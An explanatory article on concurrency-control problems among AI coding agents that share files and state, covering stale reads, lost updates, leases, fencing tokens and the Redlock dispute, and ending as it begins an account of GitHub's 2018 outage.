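# Coordination hazards when several AI agents share mutable state

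## Shared state, stale reads and lost updates

Coordination hazards are errors caused by the timing of several agents' work, even when no single agent makes a mistake. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and changing things outside it. Shared state is anything more than one agent can read and change, such as files, database rows, notes, or the objects that describe a running server cluster. When two agents work on the same state at once, one can erase the other's work without either noticing, or act on a fact that stopped being true while it was still generating text.

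Database researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name concurrency control, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. It matters for AI because developers now routinely run agents side by side. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the parallel teams in Anthropic's Claude Code, the background agents in OpenAI's Codex and in Cursor, and Kimi Agent Swarm, which puts up to a hundred agents on one job.

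### How an agent reads and writes

A language model reads a file or a server's state by generating a request, such as one to read `utils.py`. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, the running text from which the model generates everything that follows. To write, the model generates new content and the program puts it in place. As Lyu and colleagues explain, the context is append-only, meaning that new text goes on the end and earlier text doesn't change, which lets the serving software reuse its earlier computation. So if an agent reads the value v0 and somebody then changes it to v1, the agent keeps treating v0 as current until it reads again or something outside notifies it.

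Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides each operation into a read phase, a generation phase and a write phase. Generation takes seconds to minutes, and the values read are usually unprotected against changes during that time. In Khan's invented travel-booking example, one agent reads "14 June" as the trip date and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the wrong date, 14 June, even though no component has failed.

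A read is stale if the value was correct when the agent read it but changed before the agent acted on it. An agent that acts on a stale read, or on a right that has since lapsed, is a stale agent. How much can go stale depends on the agent's read set, which is everything it has read that its next write may depend on. An ordinary database transaction touches the rows its code names, but agents have broad read sets because they search whole repositories and list every object in a cluster to orient themselves. It is also hard to tell from outside which part of that text a given write depends on.

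### A lost update, second by second

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how an update can be lost when two agents edit separate functions in one file. Agent A speeds up one function, and agent B fixes a bug in another.

| Time (seconds) | Agent A | Agent B | The file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads the file | | version 7 |
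| 20 | | reads the file | version 7 |
| 120 | writes the whole file back | | version 8, with A's edit |
| 180 | | writes the whole file back | version 9, with B's edit only |

B built its text from version 7, so version 9 brings back the slow function and erases A's work after sixty seconds. Neither write returned an error, and both agents report success. This is a lost update, a write erased by a later write whose author had not seen it. Engineers also call it silent clobbering. Much of the harm comes from the lack of an error, because a failed write prompts a retry, whereas here somebody has to notice that the program is slow again. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test.

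If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the file would contain both edits. Concurrency control considers a run correct, or serializable, if its outcome matches that of running the agents one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues require every read to return what the agent would have seen in that order, and every object to end up in the state that order would have produced.

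The lowest-overhead remedy for the case in the table is a version check, also called compare-and-swap. B submits its write with the number of the version it read, 7. The store compares that number with the current version, 8, and rejects the write. B then reads version 8 and applies its bug fix to that version. This takes seconds if B only has to reapply a few lines, but starting over takes another 160 seconds, so B would finish at 340. The comparison and the write have to be one indivisible step, or a third agent can write between them.

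The lost update is partly due to the tool. Writing a whole file back is what Lyu and colleagues call a blind write, which sets the state regardless of what was there. A tool that replaces one passage in whatever the file now contains performs a read-modify-write, whose effect combines with the earlier state, so both edits in the table would survive. But a read-modify-write is less safe to retry. Repeating an instruction to append an entry appends it twice, while repeating a blind write does no harm.

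### A stale read in code that merges cleanly

The main example in the position paper is a renamed function. Agent A reads `utils.py`, which defines a function `f_A`, and starts writing a new section of `main.py` that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B refactors `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. A then writes `main.py` with the old name. The conference slides, also titled *Position*, show that running the program produces "ImportError: cannot import name 'f_A' from 'utils'". Because the two agents wrote different files, the version-control system Git would merge their work without reporting a conflict. This is a semantic conflict, in which changes merge without a textual conflict but do not work together.

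Yang and colleagues correctly call this a classic stale read. Whether it is also a failure of serializability depends on what B looked at, which they don't report. If B renamed the function without searching for code that calls it, the outcome is the same as if A had finished before B started. In that case B was careless, and no locking scheme would have helped. But if B searched the repository, updated every caller it found, and missed `main.py` only because A had not written the call yet, then no serial order produces the broken import. B's search would find the call if A went first, and A would read the new name if B went first.

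Write skew occurs when two agents write different objects, each relying on something the other is changing, and together break a rule that neither would have broken alone. The usual example is a hospital that needs at least one doctor on call. Two doctors each check that the other is on duty and then sign off, leaving nobody on call. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the coding version, in which agents edit different files, merge them without a textual conflict and still break the rule that every reference must resolve. It adds that such rules vary from task to task. They are therefore harder to enforce than the fixed rules of a database, because somebody would have to write them down for each task.

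A version check on the written file does not catch write skew. A's write to `main.py` passes because nobody else touched that file, even though `utils.py` changed after A read it.

Lyu and colleagues recap a formal test from database theory that covers both examples. The test draws an arrow from agent X to agent Y if Y read something X wrote, overwrote something X wrote, or overwrote something X had read. If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable, and the arrows give an equivalent serial order. In the rename case, B overwrote `utils.py` after A had read it, so an arrow runs from A to B. A changed `main.py` after B had searched it, so another runs from B to A, completing the loop. The lost update contains the same loop, plus an extra arrow because both agents wrote the same file. A check on writes alone detects only that extra arrow, so it catches the lost update but misses the rename.

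### Why slow inference matters

None of these anomalies is new, but agents leave far more time for them to occur. Yang and colleagues compare the seconds or minutes a model spends on inference (generating its output) with the milliseconds a simple tool call takes.

A small calculation shows what this does. Assume that other agents change a given object at random moments, at an average rate r. Cut an interval of length T into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as the slices shrink. A reading has therefore gone stale after time T with probability

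1 − e^(−rT).

Suppose, for illustration, that shared data changes once every ten minutes on average. The probability that it has changed since an agent read it is about 0.008% after 50 milliseconds, roughly the length of a short database transaction. After five minutes of inference, the probability is 39%, nearly five thousand times as high.

The more objects an agent has read, the more likely it is that at least one is out of date, even if each object rarely changes. If an agent has read fifty files, each of which changes on average once in ten hours, there is a 34% chance that at least one is out of date after five minutes. This assumes that the files change independently, which they seldom do in practice. For example, an orchestrator (the program or agent that assigns the work) may split one feature among five agents that start work on neighbouring files at the same time, so changes arrive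 in bunches.

Most changes do not matter, though. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a peer appending a line to a log file that the agent once scanned but that its plan does not depend on. If only one change in ten affects something the agent relies on, the 39% falls to about 5%. A mechanical check would still raise an alarm in 39% of cases, because it detects that a file changed but not whether the change mattered. Finer tracking would help, and *Tracking State Footprints* leaves open whether systems should record reads by file, by function or by the interface that code guarantees to its callers.

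The measured rate of writes based on stale reads depends heavily on the workload. In Khan's experiments with real models, agents made such writes in 1% of cases on one workload, 35% on another and 100% on a third. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those extremes, so these rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use.

### Locks and validation

Databases group reads and writes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. They keep transactions from interfering with each other mainly by making them wait, or by letting them run and checking for conflicts afterwards.

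A lock is a claim on a resource, shared for reading or exclusive for writing, that makes any agent with a conflicting claim wait. Locks alone are not enough, because one agent could release its lock on `utils.py` and move on to `main.py`, leaving another agent free to rename a function in `utils.py` in between. Two-phase locking (2PL) prevents this by forbidding a transaction from acquiring any lock after it has released one. From here on, 2PL means the strict form, in which a transaction holds all its locks until it ends.

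Under this scheme, the two agents in the table above deadlock. Both take a shared lock when they read. At 120 seconds A requests an exclusive lock and has to wait for B to release its shared lock. At 180 seconds B requests an exclusive lock too and has to wait for A, so the system must abort one of them. If it aborts B, A writes at 180 and B starts again, finishing at 340. The rename case also deadlocks, because each agent holds a read lock on the file the other wants to write. Taking an exclusive lock from the start avoids this. B then waits until 120, reads version 8 and finishes at 280. But an agent usually opens a file before it knows whether it will edit it, and taking exclusive locks on everything it reads would lock everyone else out of the repository.

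The size of the locked unit matters too. Yang and colleagues note that locks on single functions let two agents edit different functions of one file in parallel, whereas a lock on the whole file would make one agent wait unnecessarily. This works only if the agents also write single functions. If a tool writes back the whole file, function-level locks would not prevent lost updates.

Without an expiry time, a crashed agent's locks would be held forever. Many systems therefore grant leases, which are locks that expire after a set time unless the holder renews them. Some also issue a fencing token, a number that increases with each grant, so that the resource can reject writes from earlier holders. If these safeguards fail, two parties can each act as the only one in charge and both accept or make writes, a condition called split brain.

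In optimistic concurrency control (OCC), each transaction works without locks on a private copy and records what it reads. Before the result takes effect, the system checks whether anyone has changed anything in that read set. If so, the transaction discards its work and starts again. This check catches both the lost update and the rename, because it covers `utils.py`, which A read but never wrote. A version check on only the written object would miss the rename.

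For code, an agent can use a Git worktree as its private copy. A worktree is an additional working directory of a repository, with its own checked-out files and staging area. A live server cluster has no equivalent, because an agent has to run a command there to see what it does. By the time anyone finds a conflict, the change has already taken effect, and the only remedy is compensation, a second action that reverses the effect. An agent can restore an old configuration, for example, but it can do little to reverse a sent email.

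Locks make agents wait, and OCC discards inference when they conflict. Both losses grow with the length of the agent's work. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. The better choice depends on how often agents actually conflict and how much work a retry takes. Measurements from agents repairing a live cluster have since become available.

### Isolation levels

Full serializability is expensive, so databases also sell weaker guarantees, known as isolation levels. Three of them are enough for the cases that follow.

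| Level | What it guarantees | Anomaly it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | reads return only finished writes | dirty read: use of a change that its author may yet withdraw | lost updates, write skew |
| Snapshot isolation | all reads show one moment; a write fails if someone else has changed the same object since | lost update; readings from different moments | write skew |
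| Serializable | the outcome matches some serial order | write skew | none of these |

Textbooks usually place repeatable read between read committed and snapshot isolation, as do Yang and colleagues. Under repeatable read, rows that a transaction has read stay the same until it ends. Snapshot isolation is not stronger in every respect, because repeatable read built with locks can prevent write skew on existing rows, which snapshot isolation allows. However, repeatable read allows phantoms, which are new rows that match an earlier search.

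Agents that share an ordinary directory have weaker isolation than read committed. One agent can open a file while another is partway through a refactoring, when half the callers use the new name and half the old. An agent's context can also mix file versions from different times. It may hold a configuration file read at second 0 and a client module read at second 90. If another agent changed both in between, the context combines the old configuration with the new client, a state the project was never in.

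Databases usually provide real snapshots by keeping several versions of each item, so that readers see the old one while a writer prepares the next. Yang and colleagues think this could suit agents, though it is unclear what a "version" would be for an arbitrary environment. Khan shows that even a working snapshot only makes the old values consistent with each other and does not stop an agent from writing based on them. The system still has to check, at the time of the write, that those values are current. One of the systems Khan tested skipped that check for operations that wrote nothing to the shared store, and 3% of cases on one workload went undetected. This exemption looks risky for agents, since a task that writes nothing to the store may still end in a payment.

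A strong database isolation level also doesn't prevent lost updates when an agent reads in one tool call and writes in another, if each call is its own transaction. The minutes of inference fall between the two transactions, where the isolation level doesn't apply.

### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures?

In their position paper, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers blame on poor coordination or communication between agents are fundamentally concurrency failures, and that developers should build in concurrency control from the start. They limit this claim to agents that share mutable state, but they count messages as shared state. If agent A broadcasts a plan, B sends a correction, and C starts on the plan before the correction arrives, C has acted on a stale read. Described this way, the failure looks like an ordering problem that better-worded messages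 would not solve.

To show the scale of the problem, they offer a table that attributes published failure rates to concurrency problems. It lists "inter-agent misalignment" at 36.9% of failures and attributes it to stale reads and inconsistent state. The 36.9% figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind a widely used failure taxonomy called MAST. Six expert annotators examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and the final version of the study covers 1,642 recorded runs.

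None of MAST's fourteen failure modes identifies concurrency as a cause. The six under inter-agent misalignment are resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting at odds with one's own reasoning. In the final version, these six add up to about 32%, not 36.9%. The largest, the mismatch between reasoning and action, accounts for about 13 of the 32 points and can occur in an agent working alone. A stale read would most plausibly appear as withheld information or ignored input, which together make up less than three points. Some stale reads could have been classified under other modes, but the annotators were not looking for them.

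The mapping to stale reads is Yang and colleagues' interpretation, and a generous one. Lyu and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that inter-agent misalignment, including agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, explains more than a third of failures, but no MAST category describes that situation. Khan, who has just as much reason to want concurrency to matter, argues that the taxonomy documents a different class of failure and that concurrency failures are largely missing from it because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. In some of the systems in the MAST sample, agents take turns, which rules out simultaneous writes, although an agent can still rely on an outdated read in its next turn.

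Yang and colleagues write that existing evaluations cannot distinguish capability failures from concurrency failures. If so, those evaluations cannot establish that 36.9% of failures are concurrency failures.

The position paper's other evidence is mixed. Silo-Bench, a coordination benchmark that shares at least two authors with the position paper, attributes 37.2% of failures to agents that submit too early and 29.9% to agents that fail to reach consensus. Submitting too early is a timing problem, and a barrier that makes every agent wait for the others would address it, but a failed consensus could equally come from bad reasoning. CodeR, a system that resolves software issues, solved 22% of issues with the graph that puts dependent tasks in order and 10% without it. This shows that order matters, but not that agents were overwriting each other. MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel execution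 and 4,505 without it, which is a comparison of speed. Concurrency failures among agents are real and reproducible, but nobody has yet measured what share of all failures they make up.

The case for concurrency control does not depend on that number. Yang and colleagues answer the most relevant objection, that better models will resolve conflicts among themselves, by arguing that the probability of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, whatever the quality of the model. The formula above supports this only if the agents keep using the same objects; adding agents that work on separate files does not create conflicts. By the same formula, a careful agent that rereads a file five seconds before writing, and works from what it finds, cuts the chance of a stale read in the ten-minute example from 39% to 0.8%. It cannot reduce that chance to zero by reasoning, because its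 context contains no sign of changes made after its last read. Eliminating the risk requires the store to check for such changes at the moment of the write.

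## A paused worker writes after its lease has expired

Most locks shared between machines are leases, which can expire while the holder is still working. An agent that has taken an exclusive lock on a file therefore still needs a check when it writes, because another agent may have changed the file after the lease expired. Kleppmann (2016) describes the standard case in *How to do distributed locking*.

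A client program takes a lease on a file in shared storage, reads the file and prepares a change. Before the client can write, its language runtime pauses it for garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory. Such pauses are usually short, but some have lasted several minutes. The lease expires, and a second client takes a new lease, edits the file and writes it back. Then the first client resumes and overwrites the second client's work with its own version. This lost update occurs even though both clients used the lease as intended and the lock service made no error. The database HBase used to have this bug.

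How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, which keep two workers from doing the same job, from locks for correctness, which keep them from damaging shared data. If a lease lapses and two coding agents fix the same bug, their owner pays for some inference twice, but if they also write to the same file, one fix overwrites the other. A lease alone is enough to prevent most duplicate work, but it cannot protect the file.

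### Why locks expire

Leases originated in file caching. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them as a way to cope with crashed machines and lost messages. A workstation with a lease on a file could read its local copy without asking the file server, but the server needed the workstation's approval before anyone could change the file. A crashed workstation could not give that approval, so each lease had an expiry time, and the server waited at most until then before allowing the change.

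A lease can be short without adding much traffic. In a trace of file accesses from V, a distributed operating system, a ten-second lease cut cache-consistency traffic to a tenth of what it would be if the workstation checked with the server before every read. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. With a ten-second lease, a crashed workstation could delay a write by ten seconds at most.

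The server in this design both grants the leases and stores the files, so every write passes through the machine that records who holds each lease. Kleppmann's clients use separate lock and storage services, and the storage service has no record of who holds the lock. An agent system has the same separation if it keeps its locks in a database and its files in a repository.

### Why the holder cannot reliably notice

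A client that checks the clock just before it writes can still write after its lease has expired because, as Kleppmann points out, it can pause between the check and the write. A runtime without garbage collection does not help much, because the operating system can pause any program, for example while it loads a page of memory from disk or runs another program. The network can also delay a write that the client sent before the lease expired. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

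Clocks add a further error. As Gray and Cheriton explain, a server whose clock runs fast may end a lease early, and a client whose clock runs slow may go on using a lease that is already over. The client therefore has to assume a shorter term than the server granted:

client's term = server's term − time for the grant to arrive − allowance for clock error.

The client should stop after 58.5 seconds if its lease lasts 60 seconds and it subtracts half a second for the message and one second as an allowance for clock differences. That allowance is enough when the clocks disagree by a known amount, but the client can also pause for an unknown length of time, which no fixed allowance can cover.

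An agent is less able than an ordinary program to notice that its lease has expired, because nothing in its context changes when this happens. The harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests, can check before each write whether the lease has expired. This check is worth having because most of the delay comes from inference, so it would stop most late writes and shrink the window for them from minutes to milliseconds. But the lease can still expire between the check and the write, and the check protects the file only if every harness with access to the file performs it.

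### Tokens that let the store refuse

Google's lock service Chubby lets the store decide whether to accept a write. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, describes a program that takes a lock to become the only writer to a file server. With each write, the program sends a count of how many times the lock has been acquired. The file server rejects the write if its count is lower than the current value. Burrows estimates that adding this check to an existing system takes only two new statements and one extra request parameter.

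Chubby's sequencer is a string containing the lock's name, the mode in which the client acquired it (shared or exclusive), and a generation number that rises whenever the lock goes from free to held. Kleppmann calls any such rising number a fencing token.

In this example, the delay comes from inference instead of garbage collection. Agent A takes a 60-second lease with token 33 and spends 95 seconds generating its edit. Agent B takes the lease when it becomes free and makes a quick edit. The last two columns show the file in a store that ignores tokens and in one that checks them.

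| Time (seconds) | Agent A | Agent B | Store without a token check | Store with a token check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gets token 33, reads the file | | version 7 | version 7, highest token 32 |
| 60 | lease expires, still generating | gets token 34, reads the file | version 7 | version 7, highest token 32 |
| 80 | still generating | writes | version 8, with B's edit | version 8, highest token 34 |
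| 95 | writes | | version 9, with A's edit only | refuses token 33, stays at version 8 |

From second 60 to second 80, two agents each act as the lease's only holder, which is a split brain confined to one file. Without the check, A's write overwrites B's edit and both agents report success. With the check, A gets an error, takes a new lease, reads version 8 and applies its edit to that version. If A has to start its reasoning over, it loses 95 seconds of inference.

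A carelessly written harness might respond to the error by taking a new lease, getting token 35 and resubmitting the same text. The store would accept it, and B's edit would be lost. A fencing token shows that the writer currently has the right to write, but not that the text is based on the file's current version. Only a version check would catch this, because the resubmitted text would still carry version 7.

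As with a version check, the store has to compare the token, record it and save the file in one indivisible step. Suppose A finishes at second 80 instead, just ahead of B. The store compares 33 with its highest recorded token, 32, and lets A through. Before it has saved A's text, B's request arrives with token 34, passes the same check and is saved. The store then finishes saving A's text, overwriting B's. A's check was correct when the store made it but out of date by the time the store finished saving A's text. A script that checks the token and then writes to an ordinary directory has this weakness. A database can avoid it by putting the comparison and the update in one transaction.

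For servers that cannot check sequencers, Chubby offers a weaker protection called the lock-delay. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby keeps others from claiming the lock for up to a minute. In the example above, B would have to wait until second 120, and A's write at second 95 would do no harm. Burrows calls the lock-delay imperfect, and an agent that generated for 130 seconds would still collide with B. The lock-delay also makes B wait a full minute even if A has crashed and will never write.

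### A gap in the token check

The outcome in the table is good partly because B writes before A does. Suppose B gets token 34 at second 60 and reads version 7, but doesn't finish generating its edit until second 110. A's write arrives at second 95 with token 33. The highest token the store has received is still 32, because B has only read, so the store accepts A's text as version 8. At second 110 B writes with token 34, and the store accepts B's text as version 9. B based that text on version 7, so A's edit is lost.

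A's work disappears even though every token check passed. A's lease had expired, but A still received a success message, so its task now counts as finished and nobody will redo it.

Whether a system has this gap depends on how the store checks for newer tokens. In Burrows's design, a server can check a sequencer against its cached copy of Chubby's state, which would show that another worker has acquired the lock since A did. To avoid maintaining a session with Chubby, the server can instead compare the sequencer with the most recent one it has seen, but this leaves the gap. Kleppmann's storage server also compares each token with those of earlier writes. The gap is brief for a program that reads and writes within milliseconds, but it may last minutes for an agent.

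One fix is for B to register token 34 at the store before it reads anything. The store then records 34 as the highest token and rejects A's write at second 95. B has to register first because A's write could otherwise land between B's read and its registration. If A's write lands just before B registers, B reads A's version and builds on it, so nothing is lost. The drawback is that B must make a lasting change at the store before it can read, and an agent that reads from many stores under one lease must register at each of them.

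The other repair is a version check, which would refuse B's write at second 110 because it is based on version 7. No edit is lost, but the agent with the valid lease has to redo its work while the late agent's write stands. If that is acceptable, the version check is enough to protect the file, and the lease only reduces duplicate effort. If the current leaseholder's write must take priority, for example because an operator deliberately reassigned the task, the store also needs registered tokens. I am inclined to use both for agents, since registering tokens does not stop a harness from resubmitting old text with a new token.

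### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann wrote his post to criticise Redlock, a locking algorithm for the in-memory data store Redis. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, designed the algorithm. Kleppmann counted more than ten independent implementations of it at the time.

Redlock addresses the failure of a lock server. If a single Redis server grants a lock and crashes before copying it to its replica, the replica can take over and grant the same lock again. A Redlock client therefore uses several independent servers, typically five, as antirez explains in *The Redlock Algorithm*. The client asks each server to store a random value under the lock's name, with an expiry of, say, 30 seconds, unless a value is already there. It records the time before and after these requests. It holds the lock if at least three of the five servers stored the value and the lease has not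 run out in the meantime. The remaining lease time is 30 seconds minus the time spent on the requests and an allowance for clock drift.

Kleppmann objects that Redlock produces no fencing tokens. Its random values have no order, a counter on one server would stop working if that server failed, and counters on several servers would get out of sync. He also argues that Redlock is unsafe if its timing assumptions fail. For example, if a client holds the lock on servers A, B and C, and C's clock jumps forward, the lease on C expires early and another client can get the lock on C, D and E. A client might also pause while the servers' replies are in transit. If all five leases expire and a second client takes the lock during the pause, the first client will still read five replies granting it the lock when it resumes.

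In his reply, antirez (2016) deals well with the paused client. A Redlock client is supposed to read the clock again after the servers respond, so the client in this example would see that its lease had expired and discard the lock. Only a pause after that second reading does damage, and such a pause defeats every lock that expires. He also argues that the servers' clocks only have to measure a few seconds to within about 10% of each other, and that administrators can avoid sudden jumps. He concedes that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which does not jump when somebody resets the time of day.

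On tokens, antirez questions the need for a strong lock when the store can already resolve conflicting writes. He argues that locks are most useful for resources that offer no other control, such as an external service or a machine that moves physical objects. If the store can check a value, he considers Redlock's random value enough. The client writes that value into the resource when it starts, and later writes its result only if the value is still there.

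That procedure is a form of registration before reading, and it closes the gap described above because B's value replaces A's before B reads. The values' lack of order matters only if A pauses before it registers. A can then wake up and replace B's value with its own, and the store will refuse B. No edit is lost, but an agent whose lease has lapsed has displaced the current holder. With rising numbers, the store would refuse A's late registration.

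Kleppmann added a note that the reply made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions. Both sides agree that a holder can outlast its lease, and for agents this matters more than the points in dispute. An agent that spends 95 seconds generating text under a 60-second lease will overrun it even if all five clocks keep perfect time. Kleppmann's advice to use a token is sound where the store can check it. The reply has the stronger argument on resources that cannot check anything, because a token will not help there.

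### Tests of etcd's locks

For locks that have to be correct, Kleppmann recommends a consensus system such as etcd, in which a majority of servers must agree on each change. Jepsen, a group that tests databases under faults, reported its tests of etcd in *etcd 3.4.3* (2020). Ordinary reads and writes, including transactions over several keys, behaved correctly, but the locks were "fundamentally unsafe" because they cannot guarantee a single holder in a network with unbounded delays. A bug made the locks even less safe, and the etcd developers fixed it.

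In one test, Jepsen issued random lock and unlock requests while the client kept each lease alive, then checked whether a correct lock could have produced the resulting history. In another, it used the locks to protect updates to a set held in memory outside etcd, and counted a missing update as a failure. An agent that takes a lock in one system to edit a file in another is in the same situation.

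Consensus determines which client holds the lease, but it cannot establish that the previous holder has stopped. The etcd developers accepted this and agreed that their documentation had failed to explain it and gave inaccurate examples. They wrote that a paused holder can use the resource at the same time as the new holder, unless the resource checks etcd's revision numbers as fencing tokens. The etcd documentation now includes advice to understand these properties of leases before building locks on them.

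A small demonstration in etcd's source code reproduces the problem. Client 1 takes a lock and waits for a key press. The user then revokes its lease by hand, or lets it expire, and starts client 2, which takes the lock and writes to a small storage server. When the user resumes client 1, the server refuses its write because its lease number differs from the one now on record. The demonstration covers only the easy case, in which client 2 writes before client 1 resumes.

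### Agents as stale workers

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies this to systems that assign jobs to many coding agents. Jarmak argues that a lease indicates which worker should be doing a job and whether that worker is probably alive, but not whose writes the system may accept. He lists three ways a write can arrive from a worker that no longer holds the lease: a process that ran short of memory resumes after its lease has expired, a broken network connection recovers after the scheduler has reassigned the job, or a write sent before the lease expired arrives afterward.

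Each job has an ownership epoch, a number that increases whenever the scheduler reassigns the job. Every write to a protected target has to include the epoch, and the target rejects any write with an older epoch. In Jarmak's worked example, worker A is running normally and has not been told that worker B now has its job, so only the check at the target stops A's late write. B's write still has to pass the usual tests, because a current epoch only makes it eligible for review.

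The check belongs at the resource being changed, such as the head of a branch or the record of finished jobs. The scheduler can't catch the problem by checking before it sends out the work, because A's authority is still valid then. Checking only the epoch would still let through a late result from a worker's first attempt, because an ordinary retry by the same worker keeps the same epoch. Jarmak catches these late results by giving each attempt its own number.

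Jarmak thinks a single durable database that records epochs in transactions is enough to do this for a modest number of agents. The recommended tests are to deliver a late result after a reassignment, restart the scheduler while work is under way, and give the scheduler outdated information about its workers. Jarmak's argument is based on Chubby and constructed examples, which show how a stale agent does damage but not how often that happens.

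Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, reports the opposite failure, in which a lease expires too early and valid work is lost. A central service stores shared documents and gives one agent at a time the exclusive right to change each of them. If the finished text does not arrive within 30 seconds by default, the service treats the agent as crashed, restores the last saved version and frees the lock. On throttled cloud machines, where model responses took more than 20 seconds under load, Parakhin consistently saw the timer run out on agents that were working normally but had not finished generating, and the service discarded their valid writes.

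This happens even if no other agent needs the document. A more lenient rule would still free the lock at expiry but accept the late write if no agent has taken the lock since and the version is unchanged. In the earlier table, A's write at second 95 would then succeed if B had never taken the lock.

Parakhin does not say how many writes were lost, so the report is best read as an engineer's observation. The paper's formal verification does not cover the problem, because its model has steps for reading, writing, fetching and upgrading but no timer.

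### Choosing the length, and who renews

Engineers chose the usual lease lengths for programs much faster than AI agents. Gray and Cheriton settled on about ten seconds, and Chubby extends a client's session by twelve seconds at a time. antirez gives 10 to 30 seconds as common for Redlock and advises choosing a lease well above the expected length of the operation. For an agent that generates for minutes, that advice leads to leases of many minutes, and an agent that crashes blocks all the others until its lease expires.

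Parakhin would like a formula that relates response times to the risk of losing a write, but has no data on how response times are distributed. A rough version is possible if one assumes a distribution. Let the time from taking the lease to writing be exponentially distributed with mean m, so that an agent overruns a lease of length L with probability e^(−L/m). Let q be the probability that the agent crashes, which makes others wait for about L, and let c be the time wasted if the lease expires on a healthy agent. The expected loss per task is then

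qL + (1 − q) c e^(−L/m),

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best length,

L = m ln((1 − q)c / (qm)).

Suppose m is 40 seconds, c is 100 seconds and one agent in a hundred crashes. The best lease is then about 220 seconds, with an expected loss of 2.6 seconds per task. A 60-second lease would expire on 22% of healthy agents and lose nearly 23 seconds per task. If one agent in ten crashes, the best lease falls to about 125 seconds. Very slow responses are probably more common than the exponential distribution predicts, which would make the best lease longer than these figures.

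Renewal avoids most of this trade-off. If the harness renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, A keeps the lease until it writes at second 95, and B starts after that. The lease length then determines how long others wait after a crash but no longer limits how long the model can take. This is how Chubby combines twelve-second extensions with locks that a program may hold for days. Burrows writes that if renewal fails, the client's library blocks the program's calls to Chubby and keeps trying to restore contact for a grace period, 45 seconds by default, before it reports the session as lost. A harness could similarly hold back an agent's writes while it tries to renew, without interrupting the model.

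However, a renewal only shows that the harness is running. The harness renews on schedule even if the request to the model is hanging or the model is repeating the same failing command. The lease then becomes a lock without an expiry time, which is what leases were meant to replace. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild form of this in file caches, where an idle client that renews its leases in advance keeps delaying other clients' writes.

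The harness should renew the lease only while the agent is making progress, but progress is hard to measure. A model stuck in a loop still produces plenty of new text. Finished tool calls are a better sign, though a healthy agent may go several minutes without one. Capping the total time an agent can hold the lease limits the damage. The cap will sometimes cut off a slow but healthy task and let another task take the lease, which is safe for the data only if the store rejects writes made after the lease expires.

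The agent can also generate its output without a lease and take one only for the final step, when the harness rereads the file, compares versions and writes. The lease then lasts a fraction of a second. This is optimistic concurrency control with a brief lock at the end. Unlike a long lease, it doesn't keep two agents from spending minutes on the same job.

### Effects that have already left

All of these checks depend on a resource that can refuse a write, and they can't stop a request that an outside service accepted before the lease expired. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and gives workers A and B the right to make one each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator's timer runs out, so it declares A dead and takes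 back A's unspent right, which B then uses. A's original payment then goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

Raising the epoch when A timed out would have blocked any new request from A, but this request had already been sent. Zhu and Wang therefore use the epoch to refuse later requests, and never as evidence that an earlier one had no effect. In their protocol, A records a reservation with the maximum charge and a fixed identifier for the operation before it sends anything. After a timeout, the reservation remains, marked as uncertain. In the example, one payment is complete, one is uncertain and none is available, so B cannot make a third.

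The right to make the payment becomes available again only with proof that the payment did not happen. A lookup that finds no payment is proof only if the payment gateway was already refusing requests from the old epoch when the lookup ran. Otherwise, the request may still arrive after the lookup. This is the same ordering as registering a token before reading.

Jarmak describes a related failure in coding. An agent opens a pull request (a proposed code change) but crashes before recording it. The scheduler then assigns the job again, which produces a second pull request for the same change. In a small fault test, Jarmak killed a worker after it had requested a change to an outside system but before it had recorded the result. The simple recovery routine sent the request again and reported success. A more careful one marked the outcome as unresolved and stopped without resending the request.

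If the outside service can never report what happened, Zhu and Wang's protocol permanently writes off the reserved amount, even if no money moved. Its guarantees hold only if every payment passes through a gateway that checks epochs and operation identifiers. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with model checking and by injecting crashes into two processes sharing a small database, but not with real models or a live payment service. If the outside service offers no such gateway, the coordinator must find out what A's request did and, if necessary, reverse it with a separate action.

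## Split brain and a stale plan: the GitHub 2018 and AWS 2025 outages

Automation without language models has caused large outages in the ways described so far. At GitHub in 2018, two sets of databases each took writes that the other never received. At Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025, a program checked that its instructions were current, but it fell behind and carried them out after they had become outdated. Both companies published detailed accounts.

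### GitHub: a 43-second break and a day of repair

GitHub keeps issues, pull requests and login data in clusters of MySQL database servers. Each cluster has one primary, which takes the writes, and up to dozens of replicas, which copy the primary and answer most reads. In October 2018 the primaries were in a data centre on the US East Coast. A program called Orchestrator monitored the clusters and could promote a replica if a primary failed.

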